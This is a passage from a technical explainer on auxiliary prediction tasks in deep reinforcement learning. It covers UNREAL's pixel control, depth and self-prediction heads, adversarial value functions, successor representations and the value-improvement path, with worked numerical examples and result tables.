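E_π[R] + λ_c Σ_c E_π_c[R⁽ᶜ⁾]

where π is the acting policy, R is its return in reward, π_c is the policy implied by control head c, and R⁽ᶜ⁾ is the return in that head's cumulant. Read by itself, this describes an agent that pursues hundreds of kinds of pixel change alongside reward, which seems to contradict their statement that the control heads serve only to develop the representation.

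Most of the conflict disappears because each return in the sum has its own policy. Suppose the agent must choose between a green button, which earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing on the screen, and a red button, which earns no reward and produces a pixel change of 5. With λ_c = 0.3, the objective is largest when the acting policy presses green and the auxiliary policy would press red, which gives 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. The two policies don't compete, because only one of them ever acts. If the designers had instead added pixel change to the reward, it would be a subsidiary goal, and a single policy would press red because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 is more than the 1 it would get for green.

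The loss that trains UNREAL does even less to encourage pixel change. L_Q penalises inaccurate estimates and does not reward large ones. If a cell can never change, the correct estimate is 0, which gives a loss of 0.

The heads still compete over the shared network, which has to provide features for all of them at once. Pixel control is therefore designed only to help train that network. Jaderberg and colleagues did not check whether the features it forms bias the trained agent towards changing pixels, and high scores alone can't rule that out. They mentioned acting on the auxiliary policies as a possible next step, and Scheduled Auxiliary Control later did this.

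### Depth as a target and as an input

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), by another DeepMind team working at the same time, reports a comparison that isolates the effect of an auxiliary loss especially well. The agent moved through simulated 3D mazes, and the simulator could supply the distance to whatever was in front of it. The team either gave the agent this depth information as an extra input, or withheld it and trained a head to predict it from the colour image. This head predicted depth in the present frame, so it is not a value head, but it affects the shared network in the same way.

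Predicting depth worked better than receiving it as an input, even though an agent that receives depth has strictly more information. Adding depth as an input provides no training signal, so the network still has to learn from rare rewards how to use it. A depth target produces an error on every frame, whether or not any reward arrives, and the features that reduce this error describe the shape of the surroundings. Mirowski and colleagues used a grid of only 4 by 16 points with distances sorted into eight bands, which worked better than predicting exact distances.

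They also implemented UNREAL's reward prediction in the same agent. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, which are larger when the agent learns faster or reaches a higher level of performance. The depth head in this comparison took its input from the LSTM that feeds the policy.

| Maze | No auxiliary task | Reward prediction | Depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped maze | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 |
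| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 86.9 | 104.3 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 |
| Small, moving goal | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| Large, moving goal | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 |

Part of the depth agent's advantage may come from learning from the full rewards, while the agents in the first two columns learned from clipped ones. Clipping was sensible for those agents because they became unstable without it, but it made an apple worth 1 point and a goal worth 10 count the same.

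An auxiliary loss also gives the shared network more gradient per frame, so it might help only by speeding up learning. Mirowski and colleagues trained a simpler agent without auxiliary tasks on twice as many frames in the large maze with a moving goal. Its score rose from 57 to 90, still below the 103 that the depth agent reached with half as many frames. They concluded that the auxiliary task does more than accelerate learning. The comparison suggests this but doesn't isolate the auxiliary task's effect, because the depth agent also had an extra recurrent layer and received its own velocity as input.

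Mirowski and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's position from the network's features, without letting the classifier's errors change the network. In most mazes, the classifier was more accurate for agents with higher scores. The I-shaped maze was an exception. There, an agent trained on depth and on recognising places it had already visited outscored the simpler agent by 266 to 244, but the classifier located it correctly only 68.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the simpler agent. They suggest that the maze's symmetry explains this, because opposite arms require the same sequence of turns and a good policy doesn't need to tell them apart.

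*Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) acknowledges that depth prediction makes navigation much easier to learn, but leaves it out because a sensor or simulator has to supply the correct depths. The paper uses only targets that the agent can compute from its own experience.

### When gradients conflict

The harm from reconstruction shows that an auxiliary loss can hurt the main task. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how, using a network with one parameter, θ. The main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ lowers both losses, so the auxiliary gradient helps. At θ = 5, increasing θ still lowers the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

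A fixed weight λ can't both give strong help early in training and let θ reach its best value of 10 later. Training settles where the two gradients cancel, at θ = 10/(1 + λ). A weight of 1 leaves θ at 5. Lowering the weight to 0.1 brings θ to about 9.1 but weakens the help at the start.

Du and colleagues therefore switch the auxiliary gradient on and off. At each step they compute the cosine of the angle between the two gradients on the shared parameters,

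cos(g_main, g_aux) = (g_main · g_aux) / (|g_main| |g_aux|)

and apply the auxiliary gradient only if the result is not negative. In the example, both gradients push θ upwards from −20 to 0, after which the main gradient alone takes it to 10. They proved that with small enough steps this rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss. The proof does not promise faster learning, and they constructed cases where the rule slows it down.

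Unlike UNREAL's auxiliary losses, the one in their reinforcement-learning experiments trained an agent to imitate a teacher's actions. The teacher had learned to collect rewards worth 5 and 10 in small grid worlds, and the experimenters then removed the rewards worth 10. After 10,000 steps, agents that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1 point. Agents trained with the imitation loss added also scored about 1 point, because they kept following the teacher to places where the rewards had been removed. Agents trained with gated imitation scored 3. When the teacher was perfect, however, gating did worse than simple addition, because noisy gradient estimates caused the rule to block imitation that would have helped.

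The noise is likely to be a serious limitation for auxiliary heads. They help most when reward is rare, but then the main gradient is close to zero or mostly noise, so its angle to the auxiliary gradient means little. The rule is also based only on a step's immediate effect on the main loss. Du and colleagues point out that a step that raises this loss now might still lead to better features later. They add that an auxiliary gradient perfectly aligned with the main one would only increase the step size, so most of the benefit has to come from auxiliary gradients that point in a somewhat different direction.

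### Predicting the network's own features

Several agents of 2025 and 2026 use neither pixel control nor reconstruction. Their main auxiliary loss is latent self-prediction, in which the network predicts its own features one step ahead. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, give it in a simple form:

L_aux = | f(φ(s, a)) − φ(s′, a′) |²

Here φ computes features for a state and action, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and f is a small network that predicts the next features from the current ones. Like feature control, self-prediction takes its cumulants from inside the network, but it sets the continuation to 0 everywhere and doesn't maximise anything. It also doesn't predict pixels, so the features can omit details that don't affect later features.

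If φ outputs zeros for every state, the prediction is perfect but the features are useless, a failure called collapse. Contrastive losses, such as the one in the agent CURL, avoid this by also pushing the features of different observations apart. Self-predictive agents often compute the target from an older copy of the network and add other predictions that constant features could not get right.

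*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for self-prediction. Some of the most successful general agents learn a model of the environment and use it to simulate the future. Fujimoto and colleagues conjectured that much of the benefit comes from the features such a model requires, and that an agent could keep the features and skip the simulation. Their agent, MR.Q, trains its shared network to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends. The value and policy networks then learn from these features with their own losses. Those losses don't train the shared network, so the main task's gradient can't conflict with the gradients from the predictions there. Reward still influences the features through the reward prediction.

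Their theory gives a reason to expect such features to suit the main task, which pixel control never had. Suppose the value estimate, the predicted reward and the predicted next features are all weighted sums of the present features. Then the error of the value estimate is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × (largest reward error + largest value weight × total error in the next features)

with the errors taken at the worst state and action. If γ is 0.9, the reward prediction is off by at most 0.01, the errors in the next features add up to at most 0.02 and the largest weight is 2, the value estimate is off by at most 10 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.5. Accurate auxiliary predictions therefore guarantee an accurate value. The guarantee doesn't carry over in full to MR.Q itself, which predicts features of the next state alone, takes them from an older copy of the network to make learning stable, and uses a nonlinear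 value network.

Using the same settings throughout, MR.Q was competitive with specialised and general agents across 118 environments, from Atari to simulated robots. It used fewer parameters than the general model-based agents and trained much faster. Later work has built on it, including *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But MR.Q differs from older agents in many ways besides its auxiliary losses, so its scores are not a direct comparison of self-prediction and pixel control.

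Voelcker and colleagues found a much weaker effect, with self-prediction making only a small difference overall to an agent that learns from large amounts of fresh simulated experience. The effect grew when each update used fewer samples. The agent could not learn without the auxiliary loss in some environments, but the loss was harmful in others. They suspect that it preserves useful features when reward is uninformative and interferes with learning when reward alone is a sufficient guide. The form of the value loss affected their agent more than self-prediction did.

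Strong agents can also do without such losses. A survey table in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists UNREAL and CURL as examples of auxiliary training, but lists recent agents such as SimBa, BRO and FastTD3 for their larger networks, larger batches or more updates per step of experience. The table sorts agents by what they scale up, so an agent not listed under auxiliary training may still use an auxiliary loss. Still, the table suggests that auxiliary prediction is one of several ways to get more from the same experience.

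In robot controllers and language-model agents, the measured benefits are mostly modest. *LAMB* (2026) reports that a language-model agent completed 95.5% of 200 simulated household tasks. Retraining without a loss for predicting the state lowered this to 92%, a difference of seven tasks, and retraining without a loss for predicting observations lowered it to 94%, a difference of three. Whether there is a benefit can depend on what is predicted. For the robot controller in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), predicting image masks raised success by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points in two settings, while predicting optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image, lowered it by 1.3 and 0.7.

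Self-prediction may also need to be combined with other heads. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) starts from a model that predicts its own future features and uses those predictions for planning. On a task with three balls, the original model succeeded 1.1% of the time. Adding an auxiliary head on the features of the current observation raised that to 73.6%, and applying the head to the predicted features as well raised it to 81.2%. The same additions raised success by about four points on two other tasks.

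Some of these agents also use their predictions when they act, which UNREAL never did. In the robot controller of *PLaW-VLA* (2026), the part that produces actions receives the predicted future features as an input. Retraining without the prediction loss lowered success from 97.4% to 96.3% on one set of tasks and from 72.7% to 67.6% on another. That loss both shapes the features and makes the forecast informative, so the prediction head does more than help train the features. The prediction is still not a subsidiary goal, because the controller uses it as information and its training does not favour one predicted future for its own sake.

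## Four rooms: which features a set of predictions selects

UNREAL's scores showed that auxiliary heads can improve a shared network, but not which features they cause it to learn. In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) derived an answer for an idealised network, in which every head is linear and the layers below can compute any function of the state. In such a network, the value functions that the heads predict determine what the features can express. They explored the theory in a grid world of four connected rooms.

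### Features as a subspace

In an environment with n states, a value function is a list of n numbers, one per state, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. Each feature is also a point in this space. A linear head outputs a weighted sum of the features, so with d features, every head's output lies in the same d-dimensional subspace. One feature gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. If a value function V lies outside the subspace, a head's best approximation is V̂, the nearest point inside it.

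For a single fixed policy this limit hardly matters, since one feature equal to the policy's value function lets a head reproduce it exactly. But that feature may be of little use once the policy changes, so Bellemare and colleagues looked for features that fit many value functions at once. They proved that the average squared error

E[ ‖V̂ − V‖² ]

is smallest when the features span the first d principal components of the value functions. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix E[VVᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.)

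The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. Each V splits into a part inside the subspace, V̂, and a perpendicular part, the error, and their squared lengths sum to ‖V‖². The features don't affect ‖V‖², so minimising the squared length of the error is the same as maximising that of V̂. The first principal component is the direction that captures the most squared length on average. The second captures the most among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Statisticians usually subtract the mean before computing principal components, but here it stays in, so a shape common to all the value functions counts too.

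The result determines the subspace but not the individual features. A network's heads can make the same predictions from the features u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ as from u₁ and u₂. So even if the theory describes a trained network perfectly, its units need not look like principal components.

### Three states and one feature

Suppose three states lead in a line to an exit and the discount is 0.5. The main task gives a reward of 4 on the step out of the third state, so the main head's values are (1, 2, 4). An auxiliary cumulant is 1 on the step out of the first state and 0 afterwards, so its values are (1, 0, 0). The shared network has only one feature, so it cannot fit both heads.

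Adding VVᵀ for the two value functions gives a matrix with rows (2, 2, 4), (2, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 16). Its top eigenvector is proportional to (1.05, 2, 4), which is nearly parallel to the main value function. The main head's squared error is about 0.002 out of a possible 21. The auxiliary head's values have a squared length of only 1, and nearly all of that remains as error.

The outcome depends on the units of the auxiliary cumulant:

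| Auxiliary cumulant multiplied by | Best feature | Main head's squared error (of 21) | Share of auxiliary values' squared length left as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.05, 2, 4) | 0.002 | 95% |
| 3 | (1.71, 2, 4) | 0.44 | 87% |
| 5 | (8.39, 2, 4) | 12.1 | 22% |
| 10 | (81.2, 2, 4) | 19.5 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the main head's best estimates are (1.24, 0.03, 0.06), although the true values are still (1, 2, 4). The estimate is highest in the state farthest from the reward. The auxiliary head predicts the same quantity in every row, only in different units.

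Multiplying a cumulant by 10 multiplies its squared errors by 100. This has the same effect on the best feature as raising the head's loss weight λ from 1 to 100, or attaching 100 identical copies of the head. UNREAL's 400 pixel-control heads can dominate the features in the same way, because they act like copies of one another to the extent that neighbouring patches of the screen change together.

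A second feature removes the conflict, because two features can span both value functions and reduce both errors to zero at any scale. Scale affects which predictions are less accurate only when representing all the value functions takes more independent features than the shared network has. In that case, a designer can widen the network, rescale the cumulants or remove heads.

### Adversarial value functions

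The theorem leaves open which value functions to predict. One ambitious answer is to prepare for every policy the agent might follow. With the reward fixed, each policy has one value function. Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues proved in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that these value functions together form a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may have dents. If a policy changes in only one state, its value function moves along a straight line, and the values at one end of that line are at least as high as those at the other end in every state.

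The value can move unevenly along the line as the policy changes. Suppose an agent in a single state can wait, which gives no reward, or exit, which gives a reward of 1. If it exits with probability μ, the state's value is μ/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). With γ = 0.5, a policy halfway between always waiting and always exiting has a value of 2/3, whereas even movement would give 1/2.

Bellemare and colleagues measured a set of features by its largest squared error over all policies. They showed that this largest error can always be found at a corner of the polytope's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the polytope. This is because the value function farthest from the feature subspace is farthest in some direction perpendicular to the subspace, and a flat-sided shape always has a corner among its farthest points in any direction. Each corner is the value function of a deterministic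 policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. Bellemare and colleagues call these corners adversarial value functions, or AVFs, because they are the hardest cases for the features.

Least-squares policy iteration is a control algorithm that alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. Its final policy's shortfall is at most the worst-case error times a constant that depends on the environment, so keeping that error small limits the shortfall. Features fitted to one policy's value function don't come with this guarantee because they may fit the next policy's value function badly.

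To pick out one AVF, give every state x a positive or negative weight δ(x), called its interest, and find the policy that maximises

Σₓ δ(x) V(x)

If no interest is negative, an optimal policy for the main task maximises this sum. With mixed signs, the policy seeks reward in some states and avoids it in others. What it does in a state depends on the discounted interest that flows through that state,

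d = δ + γPᵀd

where P holds the policy's transition probabilities. The policy chooses the best next states where d is positive and the worst where d is negative. For example, suppose that state A leads only to B, nothing else leads to A or B, and γ is 0.5. If A has an interest of 1 and B has −0.2, the flow at B is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The policy therefore seeks reward at B despite B's negative interest, because a low value there would drag down the value of A.

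An environment with n states has at most 2ⁿ AVFs, because each corresponds to a choice between seeking and avoiding reward in every state. The four-room grid has 104 states and four actions, so it has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies (about 4 × 10⁶²) but at most 2¹⁰⁴ AVFs (about 2 × 10³¹), which is still far too many to list.

Finding even one AVF for a given interest function is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Bellemare and colleagues proved this with an environment that encodes the set-cover problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. States that stand for items have positive interest and lead to states that stand for sets. The set states have negative interest, and each can lead either to a reward or to nothing. The maximising policy gets every item state to the reward while sending as few set states there as possible, so finding this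 policy solves the set-cover problem.

They therefore replaced the worst-case error with the average error over a sample of AVFs. The principal-component theorem applies to that average, which has the same form as an ordinary sum of auxiliary losses.

### Features and control in four rooms

The agent can move in four directions, and reaching the top-right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Bellemare and colleagues drew 1,000 random interest functions and searched for each one's AVF by gradually adjusting a policy. The AVFs they found are approximate because the search can stop at a local optimum. They then trained a network with 16 features to predict these AVFs, and compared this with training on other sets of targets.

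| Values predicted | What the 16 features captured | Control performance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random policy | Rough distance to the goal, little else | Poor, even with more features |
| 1,000 random deterministic policies | Even less | Not compared |
| 1,000 AVFs | Rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant cells | Similar to proto-value functions |

Proto-value functions, which the next part explains, are features built from the environment's transitions without using its reward.

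The theorem explains why the single value function failed. One target has one principal component, so nothing in the loss determines what the other 15 features should be. Predicting the optimal policy's value instead gave similar features. The random deterministic policies failed because they assign one arbitrary action to each cell, and following those actions hardly ever leads to the goal. Most of these value functions are zero almost everywhere, so even a thousand of them contain little information about the layout. When the researchers computed principal components directly, without training a network, the features again showed long-range structure for AVFs and proto-value functions but not for random policies.

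For the control test, the researchers first trained the features, then used them to learn a policy for the main task. The learning method used the known transitions to update all states at once. The researchers measured the average return from the bottom-left corner over 20 runs, and found that predicting more AVFs gave better features. The policies behind the AVFs never acted in this test, so their influence was scaffolding in the sense used here.

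To get the good result for AVFs, the researchers had to approximate the solutions to 1,000 control problems, with full knowledge of the environment, before the agent learned to solve one. They acknowledged that the procedure has little practical use in this form. The experiment supports the idea that a varied, structured set of value functions makes good targets more strongly than it supports AVFs as a method.

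### Predicting visits to every state

AVFs keep the reward fixed and vary the policy. One can instead keep the policy fixed and vary the cumulant, giving each state a prediction head whose cumulant is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. Together, the heads estimate the successor representation. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this representation on the principle that estimates should generalize between two states to the extent that similar states follow them.

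Entry M(s, s′) of the successor representation is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s, counting the present step as a visit. If T holds the policy's transition probabilities,

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. For the line of three states, the entries are:

| From | Visits to first state | Visits to second state | Visits to third state |
|---|---|---|---|
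| First state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second state | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third state | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A state's value is the sum along its row of each entry times the reward in the state visited. With rewards of (0, 0, 4), this gives (1, 2, 4), the main head's values. If the reward moves, the visits stay the same and only the multiplication has to change. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman) points out that separating visits from rewards gives the agent some of the flexibility of planning with a model while requiring little computation.

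Each column of M is one head's value function. By the principal-component theorem, a network that predicts all the columns learns features that span the leading left singular vectors of M, the directions that capture the most squared length in its columns. When the policy is uniformly random, these vectors are the proto-value functions as Bellemare and colleagues used them, apart from a constant term. An agent can therefore learn proto-value functions by training ordinary prediction heads. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to Atari, which has far too many states to give each its own head.

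Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, had derived them in a different way. They let an agent explore, built a graph linking states that follow one another, and computed eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that compares each state with its neighbours. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues vary most smoothly along the links. Smoothness along links differs from smoothness in space. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close together but many steps apart, so their values may differ greatly, and features based on coordinates would tend to give them similar values.

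The two constructions agree for a random walk on a symmetric graph. If T multiplies a pattern over the states by t, then M multiplies it by 1/(1 − γt). With γ = 0.9, a pattern with t = 0.99 gets a factor of about 9.2, while one with t = 0 gets a factor of 1. M therefore most amplifies the patterns that change least with each step of the walk. Stachenfeld and colleagues found that, in a building with several rooms, the smoothest pattern after the constant one had opposite signs in the building's two halves and changed steeply at the doorways between them.

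Proto-value functions and AVFs scored similarly in four rooms, which is relevant to the argument for control heads in UNREAL. The AVF policies seek or avoid reward, whereas the policy behind proto-value functions is random, yet both produced useful features. A set of targets can get the variety it needs from maximisation or from a wide range of cumulants under one random policy. This evidence comes from a single small grid, and it doesn't show that control and prediction heads would be equally good with pixel input.

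### What reward-free features leave out

Preparing for every possible reward makes the network less accurate on the actual one. In the line of three states, a single feature fitted to all three columns of M is proportional to (0.93, 1, 0.64). With that feature, the main head has a squared error of about 7.8 out of 21, compared with nearly zero for a feature fitted only to the main task.

Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, describe which tasks suffer most. They approximate the reward by a weighted sum of the k smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors and compare the optimal values v̂ for that approximation with the true optimal values v*. The largest difference in any state is bounded by

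max |v* − v̂| ≤ ‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λₖ)

Here ‖r‖_G measures how much the reward differs between neighbouring states, and λₖ is the largest eigenvalue included. Adding eigenvectors raises λₖ and tightens the bound. A reward in one isolated cell loosens the bound, because it changes abruptly between neighbours. In the paper's four-room example, the optimal policy for a reward built from five eigenvectors never reached the goal.

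Their remedy uses combinations of the features as temporary subsidiary goals. A higher-level policy, trained on the real reward, repeatedly chooses a weighted combination of eigenvectors, and the agent then acts for a few steps to maximise that combination. Three such stretches of six steps were enough for a near-optimal route to the goal. Bellemare and colleagues, by contrast, used the same eigenvectors only as inputs to a value function.

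Other work builds reward into the features themselves. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the default representation, which is related to the successor representation but takes rewards into account. The paper reports that the default representation guided agents better than the successor representation in environments with low-reward regions to avoid.

Reward-free features remain competitive when one agent has to handle many tasks. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) reports that Laplacian eigenfunctions ranked second in a 2023 comparison of features for solving new tasks without further training. The top method learns its features and their expected future sums together. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the wider family of features derived from an environment's transitions and tests such methods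 on more than 20 continuous-control tasks. These methods generally outperformed comparable agents that don't learn a model of the transitions, especially when the dynamics were complex.

### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the heads train on exact values. Most agents bootstrap instead, and *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) proved that bootstrapping generally selects different features.

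It also gives every state equal weight, but a real agent trains more on the states it visits more often. Le Lan and colleagues extended the result for exact targets to this case. The features are still principal components, but errors in frequently visited states count for more. Suppose 98% of the training samples in the three-state example come from the first state and 1% from each of the others, with the auxiliary cumulant at its original scale. The best feature becomes proportional to (1.90, 2, 4), and the main head's estimates are about (1.05, 1.10, 2.20). The estimate for the state next to the reward is barely half the true value, because errors in that state hardly affect the loss.

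Unequal weights can be useful. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) argues for weighting states by how often they appear in the training data, since a uniform sample of all possible inputs may contain irrelevant or even impossible states. But when an agent is searching for rare rewards, this weighting may neglect the states that matter most, because the agent may have seldom visited them.

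The least realistic assumption is that the network has unlimited capacity below the last layer. In the four-room experiments, each cell had its own input unit, so the network could assign features to one cell without affecting another. A network that sees images has to compute features for similar images with the same parameters, and it may be unable to produce the best subspace or may fail to find it during training. Farebrother and colleagues say that the effect of individual tasks on networks of fixed size is not fully understood. The theorem also assumes linear heads, but UNREAL has an upsampling network between its shared features and its pixel-control outputs.

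Even if all these assumptions held, accurate values would not guarantee good actions, because only errors in the difference between actions' values affect the choice. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 11. Estimates of 0 and 1 are far off but still rank the better action first, while estimates of 10.6 and 10.4 are much closer but rank it second.

Ollivier worked out which features give the best performance on three kinds of unknown future task: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards everywhere, and collecting a few scattered rewards of either sign. The same features were best for all three. In the simplest case, with deterministic transitions and γ close to 1, they are the top eigenvectors of M + M*, where M is the successor representation over states and actions and M* is its time-reversed counterpart. They are close to the Laplacian eigenvectors, though generally not identical,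 and this closeness may explain why the Laplacian eigenvectors do well in practice. When γ is close to 0, the best features instead capture fine, short-range differences. The proof requires a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy, so the result may not apply to an agent that learns to behave very differently from that policy. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning these features.

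### Generalising from a sample of states

Features that can express a value function may still make it hard to learn from limited data. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, separate these problems. Approximation error is what remains with the best possible head weights, and estimation error comes from fitting the weights to a limited sample of returns. They relate the estimation error to the features' effective dimension,

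d_eff = n · maxᵢ ‖Peᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the list with 1 for state i and 0 elsewhere, and P projects it onto the feature subspace. The effective dimension lies between the number of features and the number of states. It is high when some state's value tells the learner little about the values of others.

A constant feature has an effective dimension of 1, since a sample from any state is equally informative about all the others. In the three-state example, the feature (1.05, 2, 4) has an effective dimension of 2.3. Multiplying the auxiliary cumulant by 10 changes the feature to (81.2, 2, 4) and raises its effective dimension to almost exactly 3, the maximum. This feature is much larger in the first state than in the other two, so a sample from either of those gives very little information about the feature's weight.

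For m sampled states, noise of size σ in the returns and approximation error A, the error above that of the true value function is at most about

A + (d_eff/m)A + σ²d/m + (d_eff/m²)B²

where B is the largest approximation error in any one state, and constants and logarithmic factors are left out. The bound holds only once m is large compared with d_eff. Adding features lowers A but raises the other terms, so the best number depends on how much data the agent has.

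It also depends on the layout of the environment. Le Lan and colleagues compared a 20-by-20 grid with a torus, the same grid with opposite edges joined, using successor-representation features for a random policy. The singular values of M were almost identical, so adding features reduced the approximation error at a similar rate in both. But the effective dimension stayed close to the number of features on the torus and grew much faster on the grid. When they fitted value functions to returns from 300 sampled states, the torus features generalised significantly better. They also proved that the effective dimension can equal the number of features on a one-dimensional torus, where the features are sine and cosine waves.

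In four rooms, successor-representation features generalised well but had a higher approximation error than two kinds of features that use the reward. This fits the pattern in the three-state example, where ignoring the reward makes a feature useful for more tasks but less accurate on any one of them. Random features had a very high approximation error.

Le Lan and colleagues then estimated the effective dimension of the last hidden layer in five agents trained on 60 Atari games. The lower an agent's effective dimension, the higher its score. To test whether the dimension itself matters, they added an auxiliary loss that penalises large feature values in any state, and trained an agent from a fixed dataset on 17 games. Its average return rose, and its effective dimension was lower for the first 80 iterations of training. But the loss also prevented the features from collapsing into fewer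 independent directions, so the improvement may have come from a richer subspace instead of better generalisation within it.

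## Random cumulants on Atari: how features form during learning

The theory behind the four-room experiments describes the best features for a fixed set of value functions. But the value functions a learning agent has to estimate change every time its policy improves. Its features also form gradually, and it has to act with the ones it has so far. The features therefore depend on the order of the training targets and on the rule used to fit the network to them.

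### The value-improvement path

In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define the path as the sequence of value functions that an agent passes through as it improves. Each function gives every state and action a value at least as high as the previous function did, and the last is the value function of the optimal policy.

Suppose three states in a line have an exit at each end. Leaving on the right earns 4, leaving on the left earns 8, and the discount is 0.5. If an agent always goes right, the states have values (1, 2, 4). The agent then learns to exit left from the first state, which changes the values to (8, 2, 4), and later to go left from the second state too, which changes them to (8, 4, 4). A single feature proportional to (1, 2, 4) fits the first value function perfectly, but its best fit to the second is (1.33, 2.67, 5.33), which gives the first state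 a sixth of its true value. Features fitted to older value functions can help with later ones. A feature fitted to the second function leaves a squared error of 3.8 on the third, and adding a feature fitted to the first lowers the error to 3.2.

Dabney and colleagues adapted a known bound for policy iteration. If the features can fit every value function along the way to within ε, the eventual policy's values fall short of the optimal ones by at most

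2γε / (1 − γ)²

with errors averaged over suitable distributions of states. With γ = 0.9 this is 180ε, so the guarantee is loose. But the features need to fit only the value functions on the path, a much smaller set than adversarial value functions are meant to cover.

An agent can't train on future value functions, so Dabney and colleagues tested whether past ones are a good substitute. They added one of four sets of auxiliary heads to Double DQN, an agent that normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. Each agent played 57 Atari games for 200 million frames.

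| Auxiliary task | Policy each head evaluates | Signal it sums | Correlation of future error with future score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −0.52 |
| Cumulant values | The best policy for a random cumulant | That random cumulant | 0.37 |
| Cumulant policies | The best policy for a random cumulant | Main reward | −0.29 |
| Past policies | One of the agent's own recent policies | Main reward | −0.995 |
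| Past mixtures | The current policy, learned at a different speed by each head | Main reward | −0.90 |

The researchers saved each network every 2 million frames. After training, they measured how well linear heads on each saved network's features could fit the value functions of the 15 networks saved before it and the 15 saved after it. An agent's error on future value functions predicted its long-term score well, though imperfectly. The two tasks based on the agent's own past did best, and learning the value-improvement path roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores. Past mixtures also raised the mean score of Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines several improvements to DQN, but left its median unchanged.

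The last column of the table compares points within one agent's training. For past policies, features with a lower error on future value functions almost always preceded higher scores. Dabney and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that better features caused the higher scores, since an agent improving for any reason is likely to have both.

Random cumulants did worst overall of the four auxiliary tasks. This fits the path argument, since their value functions need not resemble any that the agent will have to estimate. But they did best in some of the games where reward is hardest to find. The explanation lies in what happens to features when there is no reward to learn from.

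### How bootstrapping turns a value function

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, treat training as continuous motion. If P holds the transition probabilities under a fixed policy and R the expected rewards, temporal-difference learning moves the estimates V according to

dV/dt = R + γPV − V

Monte Carlo learning, which uses the complete return, instead moves V straight towards the true value function. Both methods reach the same values, but through different intermediate estimates.

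In this example, there are two states and no reward. At each step, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to the other state. The discount is 0.9 and the initial estimates are (1, 0). One unit of time is roughly ten updates with a step size of 0.1.

| Time | Temporal-difference learning | Monte Carlo learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (0.43, 0.18) | (0.007, 0) |
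| 10 | (0.21, 0.15) | (0.00005, 0) |
| 20 | (0.070, 0.066) | (0.000000002, 0) |

The true values are zero, so both methods correctly shrink the estimates. Monte Carlo learning only shrinks them, while temporal-difference learning also changes their direction, because the second state's target includes part of the first state's estimate. By time 20, its two estimates are nearly equal.

The initial estimates are the sum of two patterns, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For the first pattern, the average over next states equals the current value, so the target is 0.9 times the estimate and the pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.1. For the second, the average is 0.8 times the current value, so the target is 0.72 times the estimate and the pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.28. By time 10, the first pattern has shrunk to 37% of its original size and the second to 6%.

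In general, a pattern that P multiplies by λ shrinks at rate 1 − γλ, so the patterns that change least from one state to the next last longest. When there is reward, the difference between the estimates and the true values shrinks in the same way. Bootstrapping therefore puts information about the environment's layout into the estimates even when reward provides none. Longer returns weaken this effect. With 20-step targets, the two patterns shrink at rates of 0.88 and nearly 1, so both are almost gone before the vector's direction has changed much.

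### Many heads on the same features

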